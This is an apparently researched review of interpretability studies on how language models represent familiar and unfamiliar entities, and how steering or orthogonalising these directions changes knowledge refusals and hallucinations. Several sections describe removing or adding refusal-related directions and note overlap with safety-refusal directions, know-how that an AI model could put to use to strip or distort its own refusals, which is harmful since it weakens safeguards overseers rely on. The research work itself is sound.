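In attention heads L18H5 and L20H3, the final token attends more to the name when the entity is known. This fits earlier work cited by Ferrando and colleagues that links attention to an entity's tokens with factual accuracy. But known and unknown names differ in more than familiarity, so the difference in attention could have many causes.

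Ferrando and colleagues steered the model at the last token of each name, adding the unknown direction to known names and the known direction to unknown names, and measured how attention changed in later heads. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown direction reduced attention to the name and the known direction increased it, with the largest effects in the heads that extract attributes.

As a control, they repeated the steering with 10 random SAE latents at the same layer and strength. The strength $\alpha$ was 100 in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama. For Gemma 2 2B, 100 is roughly a quarter of the smallest value used to make the chat model refuse. They tested on 100 prompts whether each familiarity direction changed average attention across later heads as predicted, and by more than each random latent did. The table shows how many of the 10 comparisons were statistically significant.

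| Model | Known direction raised attention | Unknown direction lowered attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10/10 | 1/10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7/10 | 10/10 |

Each fraction is weaker evidence than ten separate experiments would be, because all ten comparisons use the same familiarity direction. If that direction were no different from a random latent, it would still have a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of beating all ten others. One perfect score would therefore be weak evidence, but three of the six are perfect and another is 9/10, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

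The unknown direction in Gemma 2 9B is the clear exception. The latent that best separated unknown from known entities affected attention barely more than random latents did. Ferrando and colleagues report that the second-ranked unknown latent did much better, at 9/10. The SAE may split unfamiliarity among several latents, and the best detector may not be the one that later heads respond to. This is quite plausible, since the selection rule depends only on when a latent is active.

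The second latent could also have succeeded by luck. If we compare each of two random latents with ten others, at least one will beat nine or more of them about a third of the time, though requiring statistical significance makes this less likely. I'd therefore treat the 9B result as a partial failure. It suggests that developers shouldn't assume the best detector is also the best direction for steering.

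Besides attention and the retrieval of facts, these directions can also influence the model's statements about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given entity, and compared the logits of "Yes" and "No". The model favoured "Yes" even for unknown entities, so its default answer is a poor guide to what it knows. Adding the unknown direction to known names reduced the lead of "Yes", while adding the known direction to unknown names increased it slightly.

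### Does the signal matter at its natural strength?

Steering may push a direction to values it never takes in ordinary text. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same known latent at naturally occurring values. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, but the test concerns answer accuracy, so it bears on the retrieval explanation.

One experiment tested entities with both a common name and a rare one, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free", also known as "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs of questions, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and increased the activation of the known latent. The latent doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because copying its value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% interval −2.0 to 1.6). Copying the whole residual stream vector at the same place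 raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly the full gain.

This is evidence against the idea that the known latent alone controls whether the model can answer, though the latent may still play a role in retrieval. If the vector at "BFP4F" doesn't contain the game's genre, paying more attention to it can't help. Unlike the latent's value, the full vector supplies the missing attributes. A more informative test would lower the latent's activation on a common name to the level of a rare one and check whether the model still answers correctly. If accuracy stayed the same, the model would not need this latent to retrieve the fact.

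Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the directions regulate attention and, through it, the model's ability to extract attributes. Their experiments support the claim about attention well, at least for the known direction. The claim about extraction needs evidence that natural changes in familiarity affect which facts the model recalls, and Che and Li's result makes that harder to assume.

### When the signal appears during pretraining

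Small models trained from scratch give some idea of when familiarity could become useful. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 8 layers and 44 million parameters (not counting embeddings) on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers tested the models on new wordings, so that repeating memorised sentences wouldn't help.

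The models first learned how common each attribute value was. Their performance then plateaued for a long time at the best level possible without information about individuals. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The models learned facts about particular people only after the plateau ended.

During the plateau, the models paid more and more attention to the person's name when predicting an attribute. When Zucchet and colleagues trained new models with the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. This suggests that a model learns where to look for facts before it stores them. Until the last phase, the model can't recall facts about anyone, so a signal that separates names by whether it can recall facts about them can't appear earlier.

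Zucchet and colleagues found that models began giving confident wrong answers about people who weren't in the training data at the same time as they learned facts about people who were. But the models were less confident about the people they hadn't trained on. This could reflect an early familiarity signal, or it could happen without one if a new name partly matches several stored names and the model mixes their attributes. Zucchet and colleagues didn't look for a familiarity direction, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

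Their setup also puts less training pressure on a model to recognise unfamiliar names than ordinary text does. Web text is full of names that occur once or twice, but every person in their training data can appear repeatedly, so the model is rarely penalised for overconfidence about a name it will never see again.

The closest evidence from natural text comes from Tamoyan and colleagues, who fitted their probes to copies of Pythia 1.4B saved every 5,000 steps during pretraining, from step 0 to step 143,000. Before pretraining, the probes did no better than the baseline. Accuracy on the facts used to fit the probes then rose quickly and levelled off, while accuracy on new facts improved more gradually. They conclude that the signal appears early and saturates quickly, which fits the results on the fitted facts better than those on new facts.

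The improvement was also small. For the finished 1.4B model, accuracy on new facts was 83.1%, against a baseline of 80.3%, which is apparently high because about four fifths of the facts have the same label. The AUROC of 0.84 is less sensitive to that imbalance and suggests a more useful signal. But these probes read the last token of the whole prompt, after the model has had a chance to retrieve the fact, so they may detect whether retrieval worked rather than whether the model recognised the name beforehand.

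Among other studies of training checkpoints, *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) follows the heads and feed-forward layers involved in factual recall through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model, and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows linguistic features. None of these studies tracks the familiarity directions, so we don't know when the directions form or whether they appear before or after the heads that extract attributes.

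A crosscoder learns one dictionary shared by all checkpoints, with a separate direction for each feature at each checkpoint. The length of that direction shows how strongly the feature is present at that point in training. Sharing the dictionary also avoids having to match latents between SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that such matching is error-prone because dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different features.

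*LMEnt* (2025) provides suitable models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters, checkpoints every 1,000 steps, and training data with annotated mentions of more than 7 million entities. Researchers could retest which entities each checkpoint knows and compare the familiarity signal with the number of times the model had seen each name. This would also help separate familiarity from frequency. A negative result in the smallest model would mean little, though, because Tamoyan and colleagues' probes worked poorly in the smallest Pythia model.

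## Can directions found in the base model make the chat model refuse or answer?

In their main causal experiment, Ferrando and colleagues added the known and unknown directions from base models to the corresponding chat models, without refitting anything. If the unknown direction makes a chat model refuse, then a direction already present in the base model can trigger a behaviour learned mostly in post-training.

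### Five conditions

The researchers rewrote the facts in their dataset as questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?". They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about unknown entities, using 100 questions for each of the four entity types. These entities came from a test set that they had not used when searching for latents. A program counted knowledge refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases.

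To steer the model, they added a direction at the last token of the name and at the end-of-instruction tokens, which are the template markers between the question and the reply. These markers follow the whole question, so the model can gather information about it there, and it starts its reply from the last marker. They used a separate validation set to choose the strength α, which ended up between 400 and 550.

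| Condition | Refusals by Gemma 2 2B on unknown entities |
|---|---|
| Unmodified chat model | some, for every entity type |
| Unknown direction added | almost 100% for every type |
| Known direction added | slightly fewer than unmodified |
| Unknown direction removed from the weights (orthogonalisation) | far fewer than unmodified |
| 10 random latents, same layers and strengths | average and spread charted for comparison |

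Ferrando and colleagues plotted the rates as bars without numbers, but Che and Li repeated the main comparison and reported exact rates. The unmodified model abstained on 33.0% of 400 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown direction with α = 400 raised this to 79.0%, a gain of 46.0 percentage points (95% interval 40.5 to 51.5), and the rate rose for every entity type. Che and Li used a language model to classify the replies instead of matching phrases, and its labels had a balanced accuracy of 0.94 against those of two human annotators.

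The central result therefore replicates, though 79% is well below "almost 100%". One possible reason is that 400 is the lowest strength in the original range. The two teams also counted refusals differently and used different samples of questions.

Two published examples show the effect on single questions. The unmodified model answers that LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio. With the unknown direction added, it replies that it can't provide real-time information. The model normally declines to give Wilson Brown's birth date, but with the known direction added, it calls him a professional baseball player and gives the date as August 1, 1994.

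Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar patterns with weaker effects. Llama's effects were weaker partly because the unmodified chat model already refuses many questions about unknown entities, which leaves little room for an increase. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also tested Llama on questions about known entities. They report that the unknown direction raised Llama's refusals and orthogonalisation lowered them, but the known direction did not reduce them.

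### How hard the steering pushes

The chosen α of 400 to 550 is about twice the length of the residual stream vector at the layers in question. Suppose the vector $x$ has length $N$ and is perpendicular to the direction $d$. After steering, the length is

$$\lVert x + 2N d \rVert = \sqrt{N^2 + 4N^2} \approx 2.24\,N.$$

Each layer rescales the vector to a standard length before processing it, so everything originally in $x$ now has only about 45% (1/2.24) of its former strength. On a question about LeBron James, that includes whatever the model had retrieved about his birthplace. The model might then refuse simply because the signal for "Akron" is too weak, regardless of what the added direction represents.

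Random latents are a suitable control for this because a push of the same size along any direction weakens the original content about equally. Ferrando and colleagues ran one set of random latents with the unknown latent's settings and another with the known latent's, but they don't discuss the outcome in the text.

Brzezinka reports a similar control in more detail, for steering experiments in Polish. Random directions of the same length as the familiarity direction never produced a refusal at any strength, and they made between 39% and 100% of outputs degenerate. At the strengths where the familiarity direction produced the most refusals, random steering made every output degenerate. This shows that disturbing a chat model's activations is not enough to make it refuse. The control is less useful for testing whether other meaningful directions could also cause refusals, because a model that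 can't produce coherent text can't express a refusal. Random SAE latents are a fairer comparison in that respect, since they are directions that the model's own activations often contain.

### The Leo Barnhorst sweep

Ferrando and colleagues also show how one answer changes as α increases. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B where Leo Barnhorst was born, using 13 values of α from 0 to 1,200.

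| α | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Germany |
| 200 and 300 | no access to real-time information such as birthplaces |
| 400 | couldn't find any information about a player of that name |
| 500 | believes the question is about Barnhorst, "a professional soccer player" |
| 600 | unable to give details of the birthplace |
| 700 | stray characters, then a request for the correct spelling |
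| 800 to 1,000 | stray characters, then "Leo Barnhart", a soccer player |
| 1,100 | an instruction to associate Leo Barnhart with baseball |
| 1,200 | a word fragment, then an apology about real-time information |

The reply begins as a confident guess, turns into a refusal and then breaks down. At α = 100, the model still answers but leaves out the city. That would fit the finding that a push of this size reduces attention to the name, but one reply is far too little evidence to establish this.

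The model starts refusing at α = 200, about half the strength used in the main experiment, but it doesn't refuse at every higher strength. At α = 500, which is inside the chosen range, it neither refuses nor gives a birthplace, and it assigns a basketball player to the wrong sport. A developer who tested only α = 400 and α = 600 would miss this.

The reply in the last row, at strength 1,200, contains a stock refusal phrase, so a program that counts refusals by searching for such phrases could count it as an abstention, even though the model has largely stopped working. This problem should be smaller at strengths of 400 to 550, where the text in this sweep is fluent. Anyone reporting refusal rates at high strengths should still report how much of the text is broken, as Brzezinka does.

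### What happens at natural strengths

Steering at twice the vector's length shows that the unknown direction can cause refusals, but the unknown latent never reaches such values on ordinary questions. Che and Li therefore set this latent to chosen values at the last token of the name and asked 400 new questions about unknown entities.

They first set the latent to around the 95th percentile of its activations without steering. Abstention changed by 1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero (interval −1.2 to 4.2). They then raised the latent to the value it reaches under the published steering, and abstention rose by 12.0 points.

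That second figure is much smaller than the 46.0 points from their replication, although the latent reached a comparable value at the name. The main difference is that they added the direction at every token from the name to the end of the prompt in the replication, but changed only one token here. The questions also differed, so the comparison is rough, but most of the published effect seems to depend on the tokens after the name. The model starts to recognize an entity at the name, so steering the later tokens bypasses the step that carries information about familiarity from the name to the reply.

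Small effects at natural values could also mean that the method is too weak to detect anything. To check this, Che and Li took a direction for refusing harmful requests and set it to its average value on refused prompts. Refusals rose by 29 points, so changing the right direction within its natural range can have a large effect.

A further test measured how much of the ordinary difference between known and unknown entities passes through a given direction. Che and Li matched 148 questions about known entities with 148 about unknown ones. Gemma abstained on 41 more of the unknown questions than of the known ones, a difference of 27.7 points. They then copied a latent's value from each unknown question into its known partner and measured the share of the gap that appeared:

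$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\text{rise in abstention on known questions}}{\text{natural gap in abstention}}.$$

Copying in the other direction, from known to unknown questions, measures the share of the gap that disappears. For the unknown latent, the shares correspond to a net 5 and 3 of the 41 abstentions.

To find out whether the problem lay with SAE latents or with familiarity itself, they repeated the test with a simpler direction, the difference between the average vectors for unknown and known names. They did this in Gemma and, with 400 pairs of questions, in Llama.

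| Direction | Share of the gap that appears in known questions | Share of the gap that disappears from unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unknown latent | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, known latent | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, difference of averages | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, difference of averages | 89% | 7% |

None of the four effects for the SAE latents is distinguishable from zero, so the latent that can raise Gemma's abstention to 79% seems to account for little of the abstention that occurs without steering.

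The differences of averages work much better. In Llama, giving a known name the value that an unknown name has along this direction, a change of naturally occurring size, produces most of the extra abstentions. This is better evidence than the original steering that a familiarity signal can drive refusals. But Che and Li fitted these directions to the chat models, so the result doesn't test transfer from base to chat. A difference of averages also picks up anything else that separates the two groups of names, including how often they occur in text.

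The 7% figure for removing the direction in Llama is weak evidence that the direction isn't needed, because several parts of the model may carry the same information, and later layers can compensate when one of those parts changes. The low removal figures for the Gemma latents are weak evidence for the same reason.

### What orthogonalisation adds

Orthogonalisation avoids the most obvious problem with large pushes, which is that they can also move activations along other directions. Suppose that refusal has its own direction $u$, which overlaps slightly with the unknown direction $d$, with $u \cdot d = 0.1$. Steering with $\alpha = 2N$ then also adds $0.2N$ along $u$, which might be enough on its own to cause a refusal. Steering with random latents can't rule this out unless they overlap with $u$ as much as $d$ does.

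If one instead removes $d$ from a vector that lies along $u$, the strength along $u$ falls by a factor of

$$1 - (u \cdot d)^2 = 0.99.$$

A slight overlap that has a large effect under heavy steering therefore has little effect under orthogonalisation. But orthogonalisation sharply reduced refusals in Gemma 2 2B, which such an overlap can't easily explain. This is the experiment's best evidence that the chat model makes some use of the direction even without steering.

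The difference in scope between the two interventions may explain why this result seems to conflict with the 7% in the table above. Orthogonalisation acts at every layer and token, while Che and Li changed the direction at one layer and one token. Scope made a large difference in their experiment with the harmful-request direction, where removing the direction everywhere lowered refusals by 45 points and setting it to zero at one site lowered them by only 5.

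Refusals in Gemma may thus depend on the unknown direction at a token other than the name's last, such as an end-of-instruction token. In that case, orthogonalisation would show that refusals depend on the direction, but not that they depend on it as a familiarity signal. It could have another role later in the prompt, such as representing that an answer isn't available.

Ferrando and colleagues also didn't orthogonalise the model against random latents, so this result has no control of its own. Removing one arbitrary direction out of more than two thousand would probably change little. But removing a direction that the model uses heavily for something unrelated could still disrupt its replies, so the fairest control would be a latent about as active as the unknown-entity latent.

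### Why it is harder to get answers than refusals

A developer whose chat model refuses too much would want to make it answer more, the opposite of the main experiment. The known direction is the natural candidate, but it lowered refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama. The Llama result is more informative because Llama refuses often, which leaves plenty of room for a reduction. Gemma's slight drop may be partly noise, because with 100 questions and a refusal rate near 33%, the margin of error for a single entity type is about 9 points either way.

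The known latent is a worse steering direction than the unknown latent, even though it is a better detector. On 800 held-out entities, Che and Li found that the known latent separates known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.874, against 0.745 for the unknown latent, so poor detection does not explain its weak effect.

Refusals may plausibly depend on evidence that the name is unfamiliar, which adding the known direction doesn't remove. The known and unknown directions aren't opposites, so a vector can have large components along both. Subtracting the unknown direction would be a more direct way to get answers, but the only such condition Ferrando and colleagues report is orthogonalisation. Some of Gemma's refusals may also have little to do with familiarity. Its stock reply is an objection to giving "personal details like birthdates", and changing how familiar a name seems wouldn't necessarily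 remove that objection.

Brzezinka got large effects both ways with a single direction that separates known from unfamiliar names. Moving one way along it raised refusals to their maximum, and moving the other way raised the share of coherent, non-refusing answers about unknown entities from 27% to 100%. The asymmetry that Ferrando and colleagues found may therefore be specific to their latents or models.

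Those additional answers were fluent invented biographies. This is expected, because steering can make a model behave as if it knew an entity but can't supply facts that the model never learned. Answering more often is an improvement only on questions that the model refused but could have answered correctly. To find out whether steering helps, one would have to measure accuracy on those questions, not the refusal rate on unknown entities.

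### Side effects on known entities

The same issue arises for developers who want fewer hallucinations. The unknown direction makes Gemma refuse to give LeBron James's birthplace, which it can otherwise recall. For Gemma, Ferrando and colleagues report refusal rates only for unknown entities, so we can't tell how often the direction also makes it refuse questions about known ones. But if the direction is applied strongly enough to make the model refuse almost every question about unknown entities, it can be usefully selective only if the model still answers questions about known ones.

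A useful quantity here is the gap between the two refusal rates,

$$D = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{unknown}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{known}).$$

The unmodified Gemma model had a $D$ of 27.7 points on the matched questions. A constant push toward refusal raises the refusal rates for both known and unknown entities. $D$ increases if the rate for unknown entities rises faster, but once that rate is close to 100%, a stronger push can only shrink $D$.

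One could instead steer only when the unknown latent is active. The benefit would then depend on how well the latent detects unknown entities, and this one was active on only 53% of the song titles from after the training cutoff. With a reliable detector, steering would hardly be necessary, since the developer could have the system return a standard "I don't know" whenever the detector was active.

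Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026), tested this practical use on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained for reasoning. The detection result carried over, with the best single latent separating known from unknown entities at an AUROC of 0.814. An ordinary linear probe did about as well (0.887, with overlapping intervals). Vicentino then asked whether the latent could improve calibration, the match between the model's willingness to answer and its chance of being right. According to Che and Li, who cite the study as a replication, steering with the single latent gave no improvement, and removing several latents together increased hallucination.

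Steering with SAE latents may also harm performance on tasks unrelated to the intended refusals. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying features related to safety refusals made the model more resistant to attempts to extract harmful answers, but lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even on safe inputs. Steering knowledge refusals may do similar harm, particularly when the added vector is twice as long as the vector it modifies.

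Llama models are not especially hard to steer into refusing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports steering models with directions estimated for each kind of refusal, using prompts the models would otherwise accept. Refusals increased most in Llama models, moderately in Qwen and least in Gemma, roughly the reverse of the order Ferrando and colleagues found with familiarity latents. The exact models and prompts differ, but the contrast suggests that the weak results in Llama come from the latents or from its high refusal rate before steering, rather than from a general resistance to steering.

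### Asking the model whether it knows

The yes/no test measures what a model claims about its knowledge, not whether it declines to answer. Ferrando and colleagues used the prompt "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no. Answer:", substituting other entity types and names, and steered only at the last token of the name. The two directions shifted Gemma 2 2B's preference for "Yes", and Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern.

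They don't say whether this was the base or the chat checkpoint, but it was probably the base model. The prompt is a text to complete, with no chat template, and the next part of their paper opens by describing the work so far as a study of base models. If so, the test would show that the directions already have some influence on statements about knowledge before a model learns to refuse, but it wouldn't be evidence of transfer from base to chat.

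The influence may also be too small to change any answers. If the logit of "Yes" exceeds that of "No" by 4, then "Yes" is about 55 times as probable ($e^4$). Halving the difference to 2 still leaves "Yes" more than seven times as probable, so the model still answers that it knows the player. Ferrando and colleagues report the shifts in logits but not how many answers changed from "Yes" to "No".

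## How does a chat model get from an unfamiliar name to "I don't know"?

Steering along a familiarity direction can change whether a chat model refuses, but it doesn't show the steps between the name and the refusal. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published an attempt to trace those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model. In their account, latents that promote refusal are active by default whenever the model acts as an assistant, and recognising a name switches them off.

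### How to trace a refusal

The researchers used an attribution graph, a method that replaces the feed-forward parts of the model with a transcoder. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a few active entries from a large dictionary, but it predicts a feed-forward part's output from its input instead of reconstructing the vector it receives. Anthropic calls these entries features, but they are latents in the sense used earlier.

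For a single prompt, the method then calculates how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the next token. To make the contributions add up, it freezes the attention weights at the values they had on that prompt. Apart from constants and reconstruction errors, the input to a latent $t$ is then a simple sum over earlier latents $s$,

$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

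where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier latent and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. A positive term promotes the later latent and a negative term inhibits it. The researchers grouped latents that seemed to have similar meanings, named the groups, and changed their activations to see whether the model reacted as the graph predicted.

### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

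In the main prompt, the researchers asked Haiku for a one-word answer to which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku apologised and wrote that it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name. The researchers traced the first token of the apology. Haiku's refusals very often start with "I", so this token is a reasonable stand-in for the decision to refuse.

At that point, latents related to sports promoted the name of a sport, while a group of "can't answer" latents promoted the apology and had the stronger effect. In other text, the "can't answer" latents are active where the assistant questions a premise or says that it lacks information. On the Batkin prompt, much of their input came from latents that are active on almost any prompt in the assistant format, which is why the researchers describe refusal as the default.

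The "can't answer" latents also got input from a group of "unknown name" latents, which depended on the individual tokens of "Michael Batkin" and on a latent for first names in general. Haiku seems to treat any name as unfamiliar unless something else in the model indicates otherwise.

For Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball". The "can't answer" latents were weaker or inactive on this prompt. In the graph, latents specific to Michael Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" latents, which inhibited the "can't answer" latents.

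The researchers tested this account by changing the activations of each group:

- On the Batkin prompt, activating the "known answer" latents made Haiku name an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.
- On the Jordan prompt, suppressing the "known answer" latents sometimes led to words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" in place of "Basketball".
- Activating the "unknown name" latents on the Jordan prompt was not enough to cause a refusal.

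The last result surprised the researchers, but it is compatible with their account if the inhibition from a very famous name is strong. A toy formula shows how. Let $b$ be the default input to the "can't answer" latents, $u$ the input from "unknown name" latents and $k$ the inhibition from "known" latents, so that their activation is

$$c = \max(0,\; b + u - k).$$

Suppose that the model refuses when $c$ is at least 3. All the numbers below are invented.

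| Prompt | $b$ | $u$ | $k$ | $c$ | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | refusal |
| Jordan | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | answer |
| Jordan, with "unknown name" activated | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | answer |
| A name that the model knows slightly | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | answer |

### A familiar name with a missing fact

The last row of the table describes a dangerous case, in which a name is familiar enough to suppress refusal but the model doesn't have the fact in question. The Anthropic team found a natural example in Haiku. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in the field that Karpathy did not co-author.

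When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on the Anthropic team, Haiku responded that it couldn't confidently name a paper. None of the "known answer" latents from the Jordan prompt were active for Batson. Activating them inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" latents and made Haiku invent a paper. The effect grew with the strength of the activation.

For Karpathy, several of the "known" latents were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Strongly suppressing these latents made the "can't answer" group more active and eventually produced a refusal. This is good evidence that recognising the name contributed to the false answer. The model apparently used a signal about Karpathy himself instead of the signal about his papers that was needed to answer the question.

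An experiment on refusal training suggests that the problem isn't limited to one prompt. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that draw on what a model has stored about the subject from those that don't. The Karpathy answer belongs to the first kind, since it was a plausible guess based on his field. The researchers trained models on 1,000 hallucinated examples paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. Models trained on the second kind of hallucination refused only 28% of the time on the first kind. Training directly on the first kind raised the rate only to 33%. The paper's explanation is that the internal states behind the first kind vary with the subject, so they share no common pattern that the model can learn to link to a refusal.

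### Does refusal need a trigger?

In the default-refusal account, a model refuses because it lacks a signal that it knows the answer. In the trigger account, the model answers by default, and an active "unknown" signal causes it to refuse. This corresponds to setting $b$ to 0 in the toy formula, so that only a large $u$ can cause a refusal.

Both accounts predict the same behaviour for Jordan and Batkin, but they differ when a name activates neither signal. In that case, a model that refuses by default should refuse, and a model that needs a trigger to refuse should answer.

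One reason to expect something like the default account is that unfamiliar names may have nothing in common except that they lack their own latents. Famous names do have their own latents, and a model can combine these into a general signal of familiarity. The simplest way to detect unfamiliar names may therefore be to have an unfamiliarity signal that is on by default and that the familiarity signal turns off.

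But in Gemma 2 2B, steering with the unknown direction had a much larger effect than steering with the known one, which fits the trigger account better. In Haiku, by contrast, activating "known" latents was enough to produce an invented answer, while activating "unknown name" latents didn't produce a refusal. The unmodified Gemma model also answered about two thirds of the questions about unknown entities in Che and Li's replication, which would be odd if it refused by default.

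The two models may well have learned different mechanisms. The experiments also differ somewhat. The "known answer" latents may be closer to the decision to refuse than Gemma's familiarity latents, and the Haiku interventions covered only a few prompts. The titles of songs released after Gemma's cutoff would make a better test, because at least 41% of them activated neither the known nor the unknown latent. Researchers could ask the chat model about those titles and check whether it refuses.

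In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a pattern closer to answering by default in ten open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they took the highest logit among tokens that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest logit among tokens that begin an admission of ignorance. A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases.

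They then split the margin into contributions from individual attention heads and feed-forward parts. On unanswerable questions, the accumulated contributions favoured answering through the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually abstained. The push towards abstention came in the remaining layers, and on 27% of unanswerable questions it was too weak to prevent an answer.

To find the components that matter most, the researchers gave each head and feed-forward part an adjustable gate and looked for gates that were hard to open or close. A median of 5.2% of components qualified. Strengthening the ones that promote abstention, by a factor of at most three, cut the rate of unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised the rate of needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The two rates were already similar before this change, so it isn't clear that the models answer too readily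 overall. They seem to have trouble telling questions they should answer from questions they shouldn't.

These results don't directly contradict the ones for Haiku. Nguyen and colleagues measured each component's direct contribution to the output tokens. A "can't answer" latent could be active in the middle layers but affect those tokens only through later components, and the margin would then shift towards abstention late in the network. Their questions also either had no definite answer or came with a passage or set of documents that lacked the necessary information. Unfamiliar names weren't the main difficulty, so the study is better evidence about abstention in general than about the familiarity signal.

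### What the Haiku graph leaves out

Frozen attention is a serious limitation here because the familiarity directions in Gemma 2 change how much later heads attend to the name, and a graph with frozen attention can't show that effect. Haiku could use the same mechanism without it appearing in the graph. In another of Anthropic's case studies of Haiku, on a safety refusal, activating a latent produced a refusal only when the researchers let the attention weights change.

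Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. A head's attention score depends on the vectors at two tokens, so one can rewrite both vectors as sums of SAE latents and expand the product. Leaving out constants and errors again, the score is

$$q \cdot k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (d_i W_Q) \cdot (d_j W_K),$$

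where $a_i$ and $d_i$ are the activations and directions of latents at the token that attends, and $b_j$ and $d_j$ are those at the token that receives attention. A large term for a "known entity" latent at the name would mean that familiarity draws attention there.

Kamath and colleagues applied this analysis to several prompts in Haiku, but they didn't return to the Michael Batkin example. Their closest case is a question about whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads responded when the colour matched the fruit and others when it didn't, and they found no clear evidence that the model first worked out the right colour and then compared it with the one in the question. Changing a "No" to a "Yes" through the matching heads took stronger steering than changing a "Yes" to a "No" through the mismatch heads. Haiku thus has active signals for something being wrong as well as for something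 being right. Its "unknown name" latents might work similarly, but nobody has reported the attention analysis that would show it.

Another concern is that the interventions needed activations that were high compared with those on the original prompts. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Strong steering in Gemma also had much larger effects than changes within the natural range.

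The Haiku study also covers only one chat model and no base model. When the researchers ran Haiku without the assistant format and gave it a sentence about the sport Michael Batkin plays, it completed the sentence with "Pickleball". This imitates a base model's situation, but the weights are still those of the chat model. The result therefore shows that refusal depends on the assistant format, but not whether the "known entity" latents already existed before fine-tuning connected them to the "can't answer" group.

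### What knowledge refusals share with safety refusals

The same apology can open a safety refusal, so the final steps to "I don't know" may not be specific to missing knowledge. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four prompts. Each set contains one prompt for each kind of refusal and a closely worded control for each that the model should answer. One worked example asks how to find a phone number:

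| | Prompt that should draw a refusal | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | the number of a character in an invented novel | the number of the Library of Congress |
| Safety | the number of a private person in the user's building | the number of the building's management office |

The researchers kept a set only if all six of their models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. Three of the models were the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers made the other three by training these further, first on knowledge refusals and then on safety refusals. They sometimes call the unmodified chat models "base" models, but all six are instruction-tuned, so the results can't show what pretraining contributed.

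For each of the two kinds of refusal, the researchers computed a direction at every layer by subtracting the average activation on the control prompts from the average on the refusal prompts, both taken at the last token before the reply. They then compared the two directions using their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In all six models the cosine peaked between a quarter and halfway up the layers, with peak values from 0.70 to 0.79. Two unrelated directions in a space with this many dimensions would almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

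The two directions overlap substantially, and the overlap also appeared in two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The study also reports that each direction, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them. This isn't additional evidence, because the component follows from the cosine $s$ between the two directions. It always equals $\sqrt{(1+s)/2}$, which is 0.92 when $s = 0.70$ and 0.95 when $s = 0.79$.

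Part of the overlap may come from how the researchers built the prompts. In the example, the knowledge prompt and its control differ both in whether the target exists and in whether the number belongs to a person or a public institution, so the knowledge prompt may look like a privacy problem as well as an unanswerable question. The topics also came from areas where safety refusals are common, such as personal data and forged documents. Questions about the birthplaces of obscure basketball players might show less overlap.

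### Why transfer is stronger in one direction

For each kind of refusal, the researchers also trained a probe to separate refusal prompts from controls, then tested it on the other kind. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

| Probe trained on | Accuracy on safety prompts | Accuracy on knowledge prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals | 0.82–0.86 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Knowledge refusals | 0.58–0.63 | 0.95–0.96 |

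A probe trained on safety refusals works about equally well on safety and knowledge refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals is excellent on knowledge refusals but only slightly better than guessing on safety refusals. The study concludes that the safety direction contains more of what the two kinds of refusal share, while the knowledge direction contains more that is specific to missing knowledge.

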